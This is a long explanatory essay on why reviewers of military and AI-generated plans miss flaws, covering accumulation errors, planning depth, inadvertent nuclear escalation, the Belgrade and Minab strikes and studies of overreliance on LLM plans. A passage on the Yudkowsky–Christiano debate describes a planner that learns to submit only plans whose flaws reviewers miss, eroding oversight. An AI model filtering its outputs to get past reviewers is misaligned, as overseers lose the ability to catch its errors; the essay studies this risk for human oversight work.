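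The mayors had an advantage over plan reviewers because they saw the results of their decisions and could change course. But they were new to the job and had to invent their own policies, whereas a reviewer judges a plan that a staff has already worked out. With so many variables, it is also hard to tell whether the mayors failed because of delay, accumulation, feedback or overload.

### A shop with one door in and one door out

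In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) removed nearly all of that complexity. They gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All the students had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered the store (96%) and when the most left (95%). But only 44% could say when the most people were inside, and only 31% could say when the fewest were.

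Neither question requires arithmetic. The number of people inside rises as long as more enter than leave, so it peaks when the two lines cross, at minute 13, and then falls. The area between the lines is clearly larger after the crossing than before it, so more people leave in the second period than arrived in the first, and the store is emptiest at the end. The most common mistake was to pick the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a total follows the same pattern as the flows into and out of it.

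They then tried several ways to make the task easier.

| Participants | Version of the task | Fullest moment right | Emptiest moment right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 graduate students | Original graph | 44% | 31% |
| 264 graduate students | 12 minutes of data, as a line graph, bar graph, table or text | 56% | 46% |
| 47 undergraduates | A store, a bathtub or the distance between two cars | 28% | 26% |
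| 32 undergraduates | Could leave early once all answers were right | 16% | 13% |

Cronin and colleagues conclude that neither heavy mental load nor confusing graphs explains the errors. Their figures suggest that load matters a little, because the simpler task, with its four formats pooled, produced more right answers than chance would easily explain. But that comparison used students from different years, and about half of them still failed. The evidence on familiar settings is weaker, because only 13 to 18 people saw each version, few enough that a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed.

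Undergraduates improved slowly even when they were told that an answer was wrong. Those who could leave early needed an average of 4.6 attempts to get both questions right, and some still hadn't done so by the end of the hour. A reviewer who misjudges a plan may not get a second attempt.

The same error could easily go unnoticed in a plan. Suppose a field hospital can evacuate 40 patients a day, and a plan predicts that casualties will fall from 100 a day to 60. The hospital will still gain 20 patients a day until it overflows, even though the falling number looks reassuring. A reviewer who notices that the question is about a running total can easily catch the error with a spreadsheet.

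### How many moves ahead people look

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimated how far ahead people think in a game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers fitted a model of mental search to each person's moves. In the model, a player imagines possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, explores promising sequences further and sometimes overlooks something on the board. *Planning depth* is the number of moves, counting both players', in the best sequence the player finds.

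The estimates of how far people planned ahead mostly fell between four and six moves. Thirty people who played over five sessions came to plan about one move further ahead. A thousand users of a phone app gained slightly less than that over their first 100 games. Practice also made people overlook less, and in the laboratory this accounted for slightly more of their improvement than planning further ahead did.

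People given 20 seconds per move planned somewhat deeper than people given five, but they played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features of the board, which cancelled out the benefit of planning deeper.

Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking the depth figures too literally. Players' own accounts and some earlier studies suggest that players look fewer moves ahead. The model plans only the first few moves concretely, and it often keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled, which inflates the estimate.

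Looking only three moves ahead would be enough to foresee the danger in the invented campaign. The attacker blinds the radar, the opponent disperses its missiles, and the attacker takes the dispersal for preparation to launch. The officer's difficulty is a lack of information. Players of four-in-a-row see every piece and know every legal move, but the officer may not know what the radar does or which replies the opponent is considering.

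The number of possible futures also grows quickly. If each side has five plausible replies at every turn, there are 125 sequences of three moves and 15,625 of six. People cope by following the most promising ones, which works well in a game where the opponent wants to win. This can be a mistake in plan review, because an officer who considers only the opponent's most likely reply will miss a reply that has a 10% chance of happening and would start a nuclear war.

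### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Strategists have studied this kind of downstream harm for more than forty years. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a major conventional war could press leaders into decisions they neither intended nor wanted. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) based the argument on a study of the East-West military competition in 1980s Europe. He concluded that nuclear escalation can happen without a blunder or a leader who prefers it, because ordinary fighting on land, at sea and in the air can create pressure to escalate.

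Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, summarises the three main causes that Posen identified:

- What one side does for its own safety can make the other side less safe. Strategists call this the security dilemma.
- In the confusion of war, leaders have poor information about what is happening and why.
- Armed forces often prefer offensive strategies, which threaten more of what the other side values.

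Johnson defines inadvertent escalation as crossing a threshold that one side considers harmless and the other considers significant. A reviewer therefore cannot locate the threshold by studying their own side's plan, however carefully.

James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, applied the argument to shared radars and satellites like those in the invented campaign. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls conventional strikes on them "incidental attacks" when they are meant only to help win the conventional war but also weaken the opponent's control over its nuclear forces. He thinks the danger is growing, partly because American nuclear forces rely more on shared systems than they used to and have fewer backups.

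*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) distinguishes three ways such an attack could lead to escalation. In one, *crisis instability*, a state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces and feels pressure to threaten or use them first. In another, *misinterpreted warning*, it mistakes a conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear one. In an example from Acton, quoted in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Russia might attack American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past missile defences in Europe, but to Washington this would look like preparation for nuclear war.

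The third mechanism, the *damage-limitation window*, works even if nobody expects a nuclear attack soon. If a war turns nuclear, the United States plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it can before they reach American soil. It needs satellites and radars for this. If it starts to lose them, its leaders might feel that they must act now or give up the option.

Acton later added a preface saying that he does not think such operations would work. Leaders might still be reluctant to give them up, partly because they might not understand how ineffective the operations would be. A Russian officer reviewing a plan could therefore correctly calculate that the satellites are useless for limiting damage, but wrongly conclude that Washington has no reason to escalate over them.

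### What the opponent sees

If the opponent had separate radars and satellites for its nuclear forces, steps 9, 17 and 31 would still disable the radar and jam the signal, but far fewer people would be afraid. The harm comes from what the opponent infers, which the attacker's staff have trouble imagining because they know their own intentions.

The opponent has to judge whether a nuclear strike is coming, but the moves it sees could happen either way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its officers initially put the chance of a strike at 1%, and that each of the three moves is five times as likely if a strike is coming as if it isn't. If the moves are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds of a strike by five.

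| Suspicion at the start | How much likelier each move is if a strike is coming | After one move | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 times | 5% | 20% | 56% |
| 1% | 2 times | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| 5% | 5 times | 21% | 57% | 87% |

The first row shows how three moves that are each only mildly worrying can together look like an attack. In the second row, the opponent's officers understand that conventional planners also have good reasons to hit these targets. Acton suggests that making defence officials more aware of this would be the easiest way to reduce the danger, and the calculation shows why it might help a lot. The last row fits Talmadge's argument that war could make Chinese leaders especially pessimistic about threats to their nuclear forces.

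A reviewer in the attacker's headquarters cannot observe any of these numbers. They can ask intelligence officers or have colleagues play the opponent in a wargame, but they are still estimating the fears of people who may not know how they themselves would react.

The two sides may also misjudge each other in ways that add to the danger. *Dangerous Confidence?*, a study of Chinese strategic thinking, finds that Chinese strategists are confident a war with the United States would not turn nuclear, and warns that this confidence may keep them from noticing the risks. American experts worry more about inadvertent escalation but are more confident that nuclear use would stay limited. A Chinese reviewer might therefore approve a dangerous conventional attack, and an American reviewer might approve a small nuclear response to it.

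### The sceptics' reply

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that these fears are overblown because they wrongly assume that a leader whose forces are under threat must either use nuclear weapons or lose them. The leader can also negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or disperse mobile missiles. In their view, launching a nuclear attack would be worse than any of these, because the United States could absorb it and retaliate with the strike the leader feared.

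Kroenig and Massa also doubt that a state could act in time. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, detected 100 kilometres away, arrives in six minutes. In that time the target would have to confirm the report, reach its leaders, get a decision, send orders and launch. They add that shared systems can make war less likely, because an attacker who wants to destroy every nuclear weapon has more targets to find. They point out that no such escalation happened in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan.

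The argument about retaliation is a strong reason to doubt that a calm leader would deliberately start a nuclear war, but a weaker reason to doubt the chain of events Acton and colleagues describe, in which the other side mistakes a precaution such as dispersing missiles for preparation to launch. Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts might cause an accident and say this may deserve further study. The six-minute limit also matters more for a single bomber than for a campaign in which the opponent watches its warning systems fail over several days.

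Past nuclear crises have ended without nuclear use, which is reassuring, but the record is short. If 30 crises had each carried a 5% risk of nuclear use, there would still be a 21% chance that none led to it. Confidence in this record can also raise the risk. Acton and colleagues argue that leaders who think inadvertent escalation is unlikely take fewer precautions in peacetime and are more inclined to assume the worst about ambiguous events in war.

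The danger also does not rule out every conventional operation against a nuclear power. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can sometimes win a limited conventional success without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect. An officer who finds the sceptics persuasive could approve most of the invented campaign and still ask whether step 9 is worth its risk, or whether the staff could protect the satellites some other way.

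### Proving that a plan is safe

Checking a plan by calculation alone can be hard when some of the starting facts are unknown. In the standard deterministic setting, the world is a list of yes-or-no facts, and each step changes some of them in a fixed way that can depend on the others. If the model is complete and the starting facts are known, a computer can easily check the plan by applying the steps in order and looking at the result. But if 40 of the facts are unknown, the plan has about 1.1 trillion possible starting points and has to be safe from all of them. Deciding whether it is safe from all of them is *coNP-complete*. One bad starting point is enough to prove a plan unsafe, and anyone can confirm this quickly by simulating the plan from there, but a safe plan may have no comparably short proof of its safety. A plan's steps can also be built to test a logical formula and do harm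 exactly when the formula is true. Proving such a plan safe means proving that the formula can never be true, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do this quickly for every formula.

This result applies to the hardest plans anyone could construct, so it doesn't show that an ordinary evacuation or hospital plan is hard to check. Most unknown facts in such a plan affect only a few steps, and software often solves logical problems with thousands of variables when they have helpful structure. The result also assumes that the model is complete. If the model leaves out the opponent's fear of a first strike, a computer could check every starting point and still wrongly classify the invented campaign as safe.

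### Checking a planner who thinks further ahead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that people cannot make a sufficiently powerful AI safe by checking its plans. He reasoned that an AI smarter than its reviewers would consider options they would never think of, so they could not foresee everything its plans would cause.

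Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, replied the same month in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the claim was probably wrong, because checking a solution is much easier than coming up with one in almost every field of research and development.

A planner can often show a reviewer that a plan achieves its goal. For example, a four-in-a-row player who sees only five moves ahead can follow a nine-move winning line once a stronger player lays it out, which fits Christiano's view. Showing that a plan has no disastrous side effects is harder, because the reviewer has to rule out every way it could go wrong, including ways nobody has laid out. This is closer to what worried Yudkowsky. The complexity result has the same asymmetry, since a single example can prove a plan unsafe but cannot prove it safe.

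Christiano's evidence also comes from fields where people can usually test an idea and try again. Engineers can run a new engine on a test stand before they put it in an aircraft, but nobody can do a trial run of the invented campaign to see how the opponent reacts.

Yudkowsky's argument leaves reviewers one safeguard, which is to approve only plans simple enough for them to follow. A general could insist on ten steps with a pause after each, and reject anything whose purpose the staff can't explain. This rule would also exclude plans that are better than anything a person could understand, and it may be hard to maintain if a rival's general is less strict.

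A reviewer will miss a larger share of flawed plans if the planner submits only those it expects to be approved. Suppose that 90% of a planner's drafts are sound, 9% have a flaw that the reviewer nearly always catches, and 1% have one that the reviewer nearly always misses. If the planner submits every draft, nine in ten of the flawed plans have a flaw the reviewer is likely to catch. A planner that has learned to predict the reviewer's objections will discard nearly all of those nine. About 99% of the plans it submits will then be sound, but most of the flawed ones will have a flaw the reviewer is likely to miss. The reviewer will find less and less to object to, and may trust the planner more as a result. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a human staff that has learned what its general dislikes would filter its plans in the same way.

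## When a sound plan rests on a false premise

A planner doesn't have to think further ahead than the reviewer to get a disastrous plan approved. Being sincerely wrong about one fact can be enough. Suppose the staff behind the invented campaign believe that the radar in step 9 only tracks satellites. Their belief might have started as a guess:

1. An analyst sees an antenna pointing at the sky in two old photographs. She notes that the radar probably tracks satellites and that she doesn't know what else it does.
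2. A clerk types "satellite tracking" into a database that has a box for a radar's function but none for doubt.
3. An officer copies the entry into an intelligence report as a finding.
4. A planner cites the report in step 9 and calls the target "the satellite-tracking radar".

The analyst's doubt and the age of her photographs have disappeared along this chain, though nobody in it lied. A reviewer who looks up the report will find that it supports step 9.

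The plan would have exactly the same wording if the guessed premise were true, so a reviewer who relies on the text alone can't tell that it is false (a d′ of zero). More time, more sleep or a second reader wouldn't help.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA's director told Congress that July that nobody had knowingly targeted the embassy (Tenet, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999). The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that procured military supplies. The headquarters was the only target the CIA picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA’s One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999).

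The CIA had the target's street address, but the military needed coordinates. Three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, did not show the building. An intelligence officer therefore estimated its position using intersection and resection, navigation methods that locate a point where lines drawn from known points cross. These methods give only an approximate location, and Tenet said nobody should use them to aim bombs. The officer chose the wrong building, about 300 metres from the right one.

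The CIA reviewed the target in three meetings, but nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found it. In Tenet's words, the mistake "took on the mantle of fact". The CIA then sent the target to the military without any warning about the location, and reviewers at European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate.

In one check, the military reviewers compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database. Tenet called this circular. The comparison might have caught a mistyped digit, but it could not reveal that the officer had picked the wrong building.

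Reviewers also searched several databases for embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship near the target. This check could have worked, because it didn't depend on how the officer had found the building. But the embassy had moved in 1996, and every database that listed it still showed it at its old site, about four miles away. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so staff paid little attention to places the military should avoid.

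American officials had visited the embassy at its new location, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 report on another subject included the correct address. But nobody had entered the address in the databases or asked those employees about the target.

One intelligence officer came close to preventing the strike. He had no role in choosing the target, but he heard about it by chance and remembered that the procurement agency was a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he phoned the task force in Naples with his doubts, and that evening he found information that supported them. He left for a training course without managing to pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's target list and phoned Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. People in Naples thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters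 but still belonged to the agency. Porter Goss, who chaired the House committee investigating the bombing, put this down to simple miscommunication.

Tenet told Congress that the embassy's location "was not a question that anyone reasonably would have asked". He may be right, but reviewers only had to ask how the officer had found the building, which they can ask about any target. They didn't need to suspect an embassy to ask this, and the officer who phoned Naples never suspected one.

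False premises can be easier to catch than interaction flaws because a reviewer can ask "How do you know?" without knowing what might go wrong. To see that steps 9, 17 and 31 are dangerous together, the reviewer has to imagine a particular disaster.

### Checks that share a source

Reviewers in the Belgrade case consulted several databases, which agreed. How much that agreement should have reassured them depends on whether the databases could all have been wrong for the same reason.

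Suppose 20% of proposed locations are wrong, and a check passes every correct location and catches 90% of the wrong ones. The table gives the chance that a location is still wrong after passing each number of checks.

| Checks passed | Each check uses separate evidence | All checks use the same records | Each check compares the location with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
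| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 2.4% | 20% |

When all the checks use the same records, a gap that hides an error from one check will hide it from the others. For example, comparing a location with a copy of itself can't reveal that the location is wrong, however often the reviewer repeats it. A reviewer who treats three checks of the same records as independent will think the chance of an error is one in 4,000, when it is about one in 41.

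The search for embassies resembled the checks in the middle column, which share records, because none of the databases had recorded the move. The comparison of coordinates was closer to the checks in the last column.

A reviewer can judge whether a second source is independent by asking whether the cause of the first source's error would probably have led the second to make the same error. If nobody had reported the embassy's move, a second American database would probably also be out of date, but a diplomat who had recently visited the embassy would know where it was. After the bombing, Tenet promised that American agencies would report whenever an embassy moved and, in future conflicts, would ask other governments where their buildings were.

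### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a false premise that officials caught just in time. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military. It identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

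Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, the kind of document commanders usually treat as reliable.

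The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that an analyst had used an AI chatbot and that the chatbot was wrong, so the military called off the operation.

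The story rests on four anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the detail about the boarding party to only two of them. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the report "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding.

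If the account is accurate, review succeeded because officials looked beyond the document. They could have reread a well-written report without learning what was in the ship's hold. It is unclear what prompted them to look further; it might have been a routine check or one person's hunch. A routine check would be more reassuring, but officials told CNN that the government has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it.

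A person could have misread the manifest too, and analysts wrote up mistaken conclusions long before chatbots existed. But AI can reduce the number of steps between a guess and an official report. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". In the Belgrade case, the wrong location went through three CIA meetings where someone could have questioned it. In the manifest case, one analyst and a chatbot produced both the claim and the report.

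The standard format may also have become weaker evidence that someone has checked a claim. When people had to write such reports by hand, the format at least showed that someone had spent time on the material. Software can now put any claim into that format within seconds, even if no one has examined it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

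The Pentagon began its own investigation in March. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest. Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials.

Their accounts largely agree on where the error came from. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American targeting records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that the school had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes at the site in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. As in Belgrade, someone in the American government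 had the right information, but it did not reach the people approving the strike.

The accounts differ in emphasis on what those people could see. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected their software to flag outdated information. But Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes an earlier CNN report that the targeting system did warn users that some Iranian records were out of date. CNN's sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway to save time, and two of them said this directly contributed to the attack on the school. One source told CNN, "It was obviously old info" (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

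Both accounts could be true, because some staff might have relied on the software while their commanders dismissed its warnings. But the accounts point to different failures. If nobody saw a warning, the false premise was hidden from the reviewers. If commanders saw one and went ahead, they had reason to doubt the premise and chose not to check it.

The role of AI is also disputed. Central Command used Maven, a system made by Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, that the school emerged as a recommended target for the first day, and that some staff relied too heavily on the system's AI. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

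Kane and Chaudhry (2026) add in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This does not show what part, if any, the model played in selecting the school. The site was misclassified years before the war, and Bloomberg's sources did not blame AI for the error.

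The military had also weakened a check that might have used different evidence. Specialists in preventing civilian harm map the civilian surroundings of a target and look for less risky ways to strike it. Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and no specialist reviewed the school. Officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether such a review would have led to a warning.

According to the Los Angeles Times, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not taken every possible step to confirm the site's military use, and that this "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

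### Reading a plan and tracing its facts

A reviewer can be excellent at checking whether a plan would work if its facts were true, yet never check the *provenance* of those facts. Checking provenance requires looking outside the plan to find out who first established each fact, how they did it and how long ago.

Following a single citation is rarely enough to check a premise. In the radar example, step 9 cites the intelligence report, which cites the database, but only the analyst's original note contains the word "probably".

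Tracing every fact would take too long. If each step of a 40-step plan relies on five facts and each fact takes half an hour to trace, tracing them all takes 100 hours. A reviewer can start with the facts that would make the plan disastrous if false, such as what a target building is used for. Even when facts have good sources, the small chances of error can add up to a large risk. If a plan depends on 20 such facts, each independently 99% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is 18%.

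Software can do some of the tracing. After the Minab strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The person said the features had already caught some anomalies. A program can easily flag a ten-year-old record, but someone still has to decide what to do about the warning.

Tracing a fact to its origin also doesn't show whether it is still true. A reviewer who traced the Minab classification back to an old satellite image might have seen a military compound, as the record indicated. They would have needed a newer image, or the analyst's note from 2019, to discover the school.

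Similarly, a reviewer who traced the premise of step 9 to the analyst's note would learn that nobody had found out what else the radar does. That is a good reason to hold step 9 until someone has, even though the reviewer would still not know that the radar also warns of nuclear missiles.

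## What happens when people review AI-generated plans

Since 2025, a few research teams have shown people plans written by language models and recorded whether they accepted the bad ones. Accepting incorrect AI output is called *overreliance*. The plans in these studies were short and low-stakes.

### Planted flaws in six-step plans

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks. For each one, the participant pressed a button and received a plan and a draft based on it, both of which the researchers had prepared with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The first task was a warm-up. The plans for the other four had six steps each, and three of them contained a flaw:

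- One plan was for a report on users' reviews of an app. Step 5 was to emphasise what users liked, although many reviews complained of vanishing reminders and unreliable syncing.
- Another was for a summary of a council meeting for the mayor. The instructions asked for action items, but no step in the plan covered them.
- The third was for a news summary to tell the managers of the Anne Frank House about new research on when Anne Frank died. The plan added steps about her resilience and the importance of her diary, which the managers hardly needed to hear about.

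Each draft had the same flaw as its plan. Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, went through a step that depended on their group, rated the plan and draft again, and then wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted flaw.

| Group | People | Intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Press "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose at least one step of the plan and identify what it assumes |
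| What if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and describe what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

People in the assumptions group accepted flawed work least often, and people in the what-if group accepted it most often. The reported test statistic implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. This was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance between groups, so the study doesn't show that asking about assumptions works better than asking reviewers nothing. The test also appears to have treated 285 judgements by 95 people as if they came from 285 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

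Ghosh and colleagues ran a second analysis of all five tasks that accounted for repeated judgements by the same person and for differences between people and tasks, and its results contradict the raw ones. It counted a response as accurate if the person found the flaw in a flawed plan or found nothing wrong with a sound one.

| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Accuracy after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
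| Assumptions | 1st | 33% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% |
| No prompt | 3rd | 52% |
| What if | 4th | 58% |

The raw and adjusted results rank the groups in exactly opposite orders, though the paper describes them as consistent. People were also more accurate on sound plans in the raw data but on flawed plans after adjustment. One possible explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. If so, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% in the assumptions group and 48% with no prompt.

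Even then, the comparison with no prompt would be uncertain. Chance would produce a difference this large 0.2% of the time according to one test in the paper, but 33% of the time according to another. Someone would have to reanalyse the data to resolve the discrepancy.

### Prompts that contain hints

The assumptions prompt may also have worked partly because it revealed some of the flaws. It was a multiple-choice question, and GPT-4o had written the options for each step. One option for the last step of the council plan was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness." Anyone who read this had a good chance of noticing that the plan left out action items. An option for step 5 of the app plan mentioned presenting a balanced view of positives and negatives, which that step failed to do.

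The what-if prompt used the same wording for every plan, so it contained no such hints. This makes it hard to tell whether people were helped by thinking about assumptions or by the options. In the invented campaign, a comparable hint for step 9 would be "The radar has no other purpose", but to write it, someone would first have to think that the radar might have another purpose.

The what-if prompt also fit the flaws poorly. It was about what would happen if a critical step failed or changed, but the app plan went wrong because step 5 worked as intended. Steps 9, 17 and 31 of the campaign are also dangerous if they succeed. The study therefore provides little evidence about other what-if questions, such as how an opponent would react if every step worked.

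People were poor judges of which prompt helped. Those who answered both prompts gave them higher helpfulness ratings than those who answered only one, but they did not rely significantly less on flawed plans.

In separate interviews, 12 people thought aloud while they worked. Only four began with the plan. Five concentrated on the draft, and three mostly used the plan for reference. Focusing on the draft is reasonable when reviewing writing, because the finished text is there to read, but an officer who approves a campaign has only the plan.

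### Trusting a plan that cannot work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes another experiment, in which people reviewed plans that an AI assistant would then carry out. The 248 participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to perform six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of its plans were sound and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans before the assistant carried them out. Independently of this, about half could approve or correct each action as it happened.

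In one task, the assistant had to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. Its plan put both transactions in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it would skip one of them. A tutorial had explained this rule to the participants. When people couldn't edit the plan, the assistant never completed the task correctly. Yet about 84% of those people said they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

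The next table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans. The last column gives the results for those who could not correct the assistant's actions either.

| Task | Plan | People who distrusted the plan | Correct outcome without human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 16% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 16% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 6% | 44% |
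| Set an alarm | Sound | 5% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 14% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, so their sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) was about zero. The plan they distrusted most was a sound plan for the most complicated request.

This comparison probably makes people look worse than they were. The sound and flawed plans were for different tasks, so people might have been more suspicious of a flawed flight plan than of the sound one they saw. Trusting the credit card plan was fairly reasonable, since it usually worked despite its flaw. Trusting the currency plan was the clearest mistake, because the plan could not work and people had learned the rule it broke.

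He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". A tidy format may have had a similar effect in the Chinese ship case, where an analyst used AI to turn a mistaken claim into a standard intelligence report.

Letting people edit the plans helped a little with the currency task but did harm elsewhere. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The share of currency tasks that ended correctly rose from zero to about 12%. But edits lowered the average quality of all three sound plans, and the success rate for the alarm task fell from 92% to 78%. People who wrongly suspected a flaw could therefore spoil a plan that would have worked, rather than just lose time as they usually would in plan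 review.

### Mistakes after approval

For the trip to Japan, the user wanted to see a list of sights between 1 and 7 October, visit the Nara deer park on the 4th, and stay in hotels that cost no more than 10,000 yen a night. The assistant's plan was sound, but when it carried out the plan, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

The assistant got about 5% of the trips right when nobody supervised its actions, and about 23% when people had to approve each one. Most people who supervised it still ended up with a wrong result, even though they could compare the itinerary with the request. Some of these failures may have been due to technical errors by the assistant that people could not always repair, but He et al. confirm that some participants did not notice the mismatch.

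Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 tasks with a high-quality plan (33%) ended with a wrong result. A newer assistant would presumably make fewer such mistakes. But a reviewer approves only the text of a plan, and the software that carries it out can still depart from that text. For example, an officer might correctly approve jamming one satellite in a campaign, and the software might then select a different one.

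### Revising a plan and trusting it more

People also make mistakes when they have all the information they need to check a plan. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, had 30 people judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. A reader can check a plan by following the robot from step to step. If a step has the robot leave room 1 while it is in room 3, the plan is wrong.

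Some plans came from a conventional search program that was always right. The others came from GPT-4o, and half of them were wrong. Each person judged two plans under each of four conditions:

| Source of the plan | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Search program | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 76% |
| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 88% |
| GPT-4o, with a chance to revise | 69% |

In the last condition, participants chose a line of the plan and GPT-4o rewrote everything from there. They then judged the plan and rated their trust in the planner on a seven-point scale. Trust averaged 4.45, compared with 3.85 for GPT-4o without revision. Neither this difference nor the drop in correct judgements was statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that revision can raise trust without improving judgement.

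Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the planner would correct itself and therefore checked the new version less carefully. But the same model wrote both versions, so the second was not necessarily better. A commander who sends a plan back to the software that wrote it could make the same mistake.

The explanations produced a statistically significant improvement, but participants learned from each explanation whether the plan was right before deciding whether to accept it. The improvement therefore doesn't show that explanations help people find flaws themselves, or that people would resist a persuasive explanation of a bad plan. Participants still made the wrong decision 12% of the time, which is more surprising than the improvement.

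### Checking less as the session goes on

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about what happens to plan reviewers over time. (This team's lead author is a different He.) The team asked 13 people at an industrial research lab to repair AI-generated plans for answering questions such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. Each plan was a network of steps for several specialised AI agents. The participants knew a lot about language models and said they usually verified the models' output.

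The study took each person between 70 and 171 minutes. The researchers observed that people checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted plausible-looking results without checking them. Over the same period, people came to trust the AI-assisted editing tools more.

This resembles the vigilance decrement, and it happened in a task that required reasoning. The evidence is still weak, because it comes from observing 13 people rather than counting the flaws they missed early and late. The researchers blame fatigue, but people who have seen a tool work several times also have a reason to check it less. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving some reviewers a long break halfway through. The break should restore their checking if they are tired, but make little difference if they have come to trust the tool.

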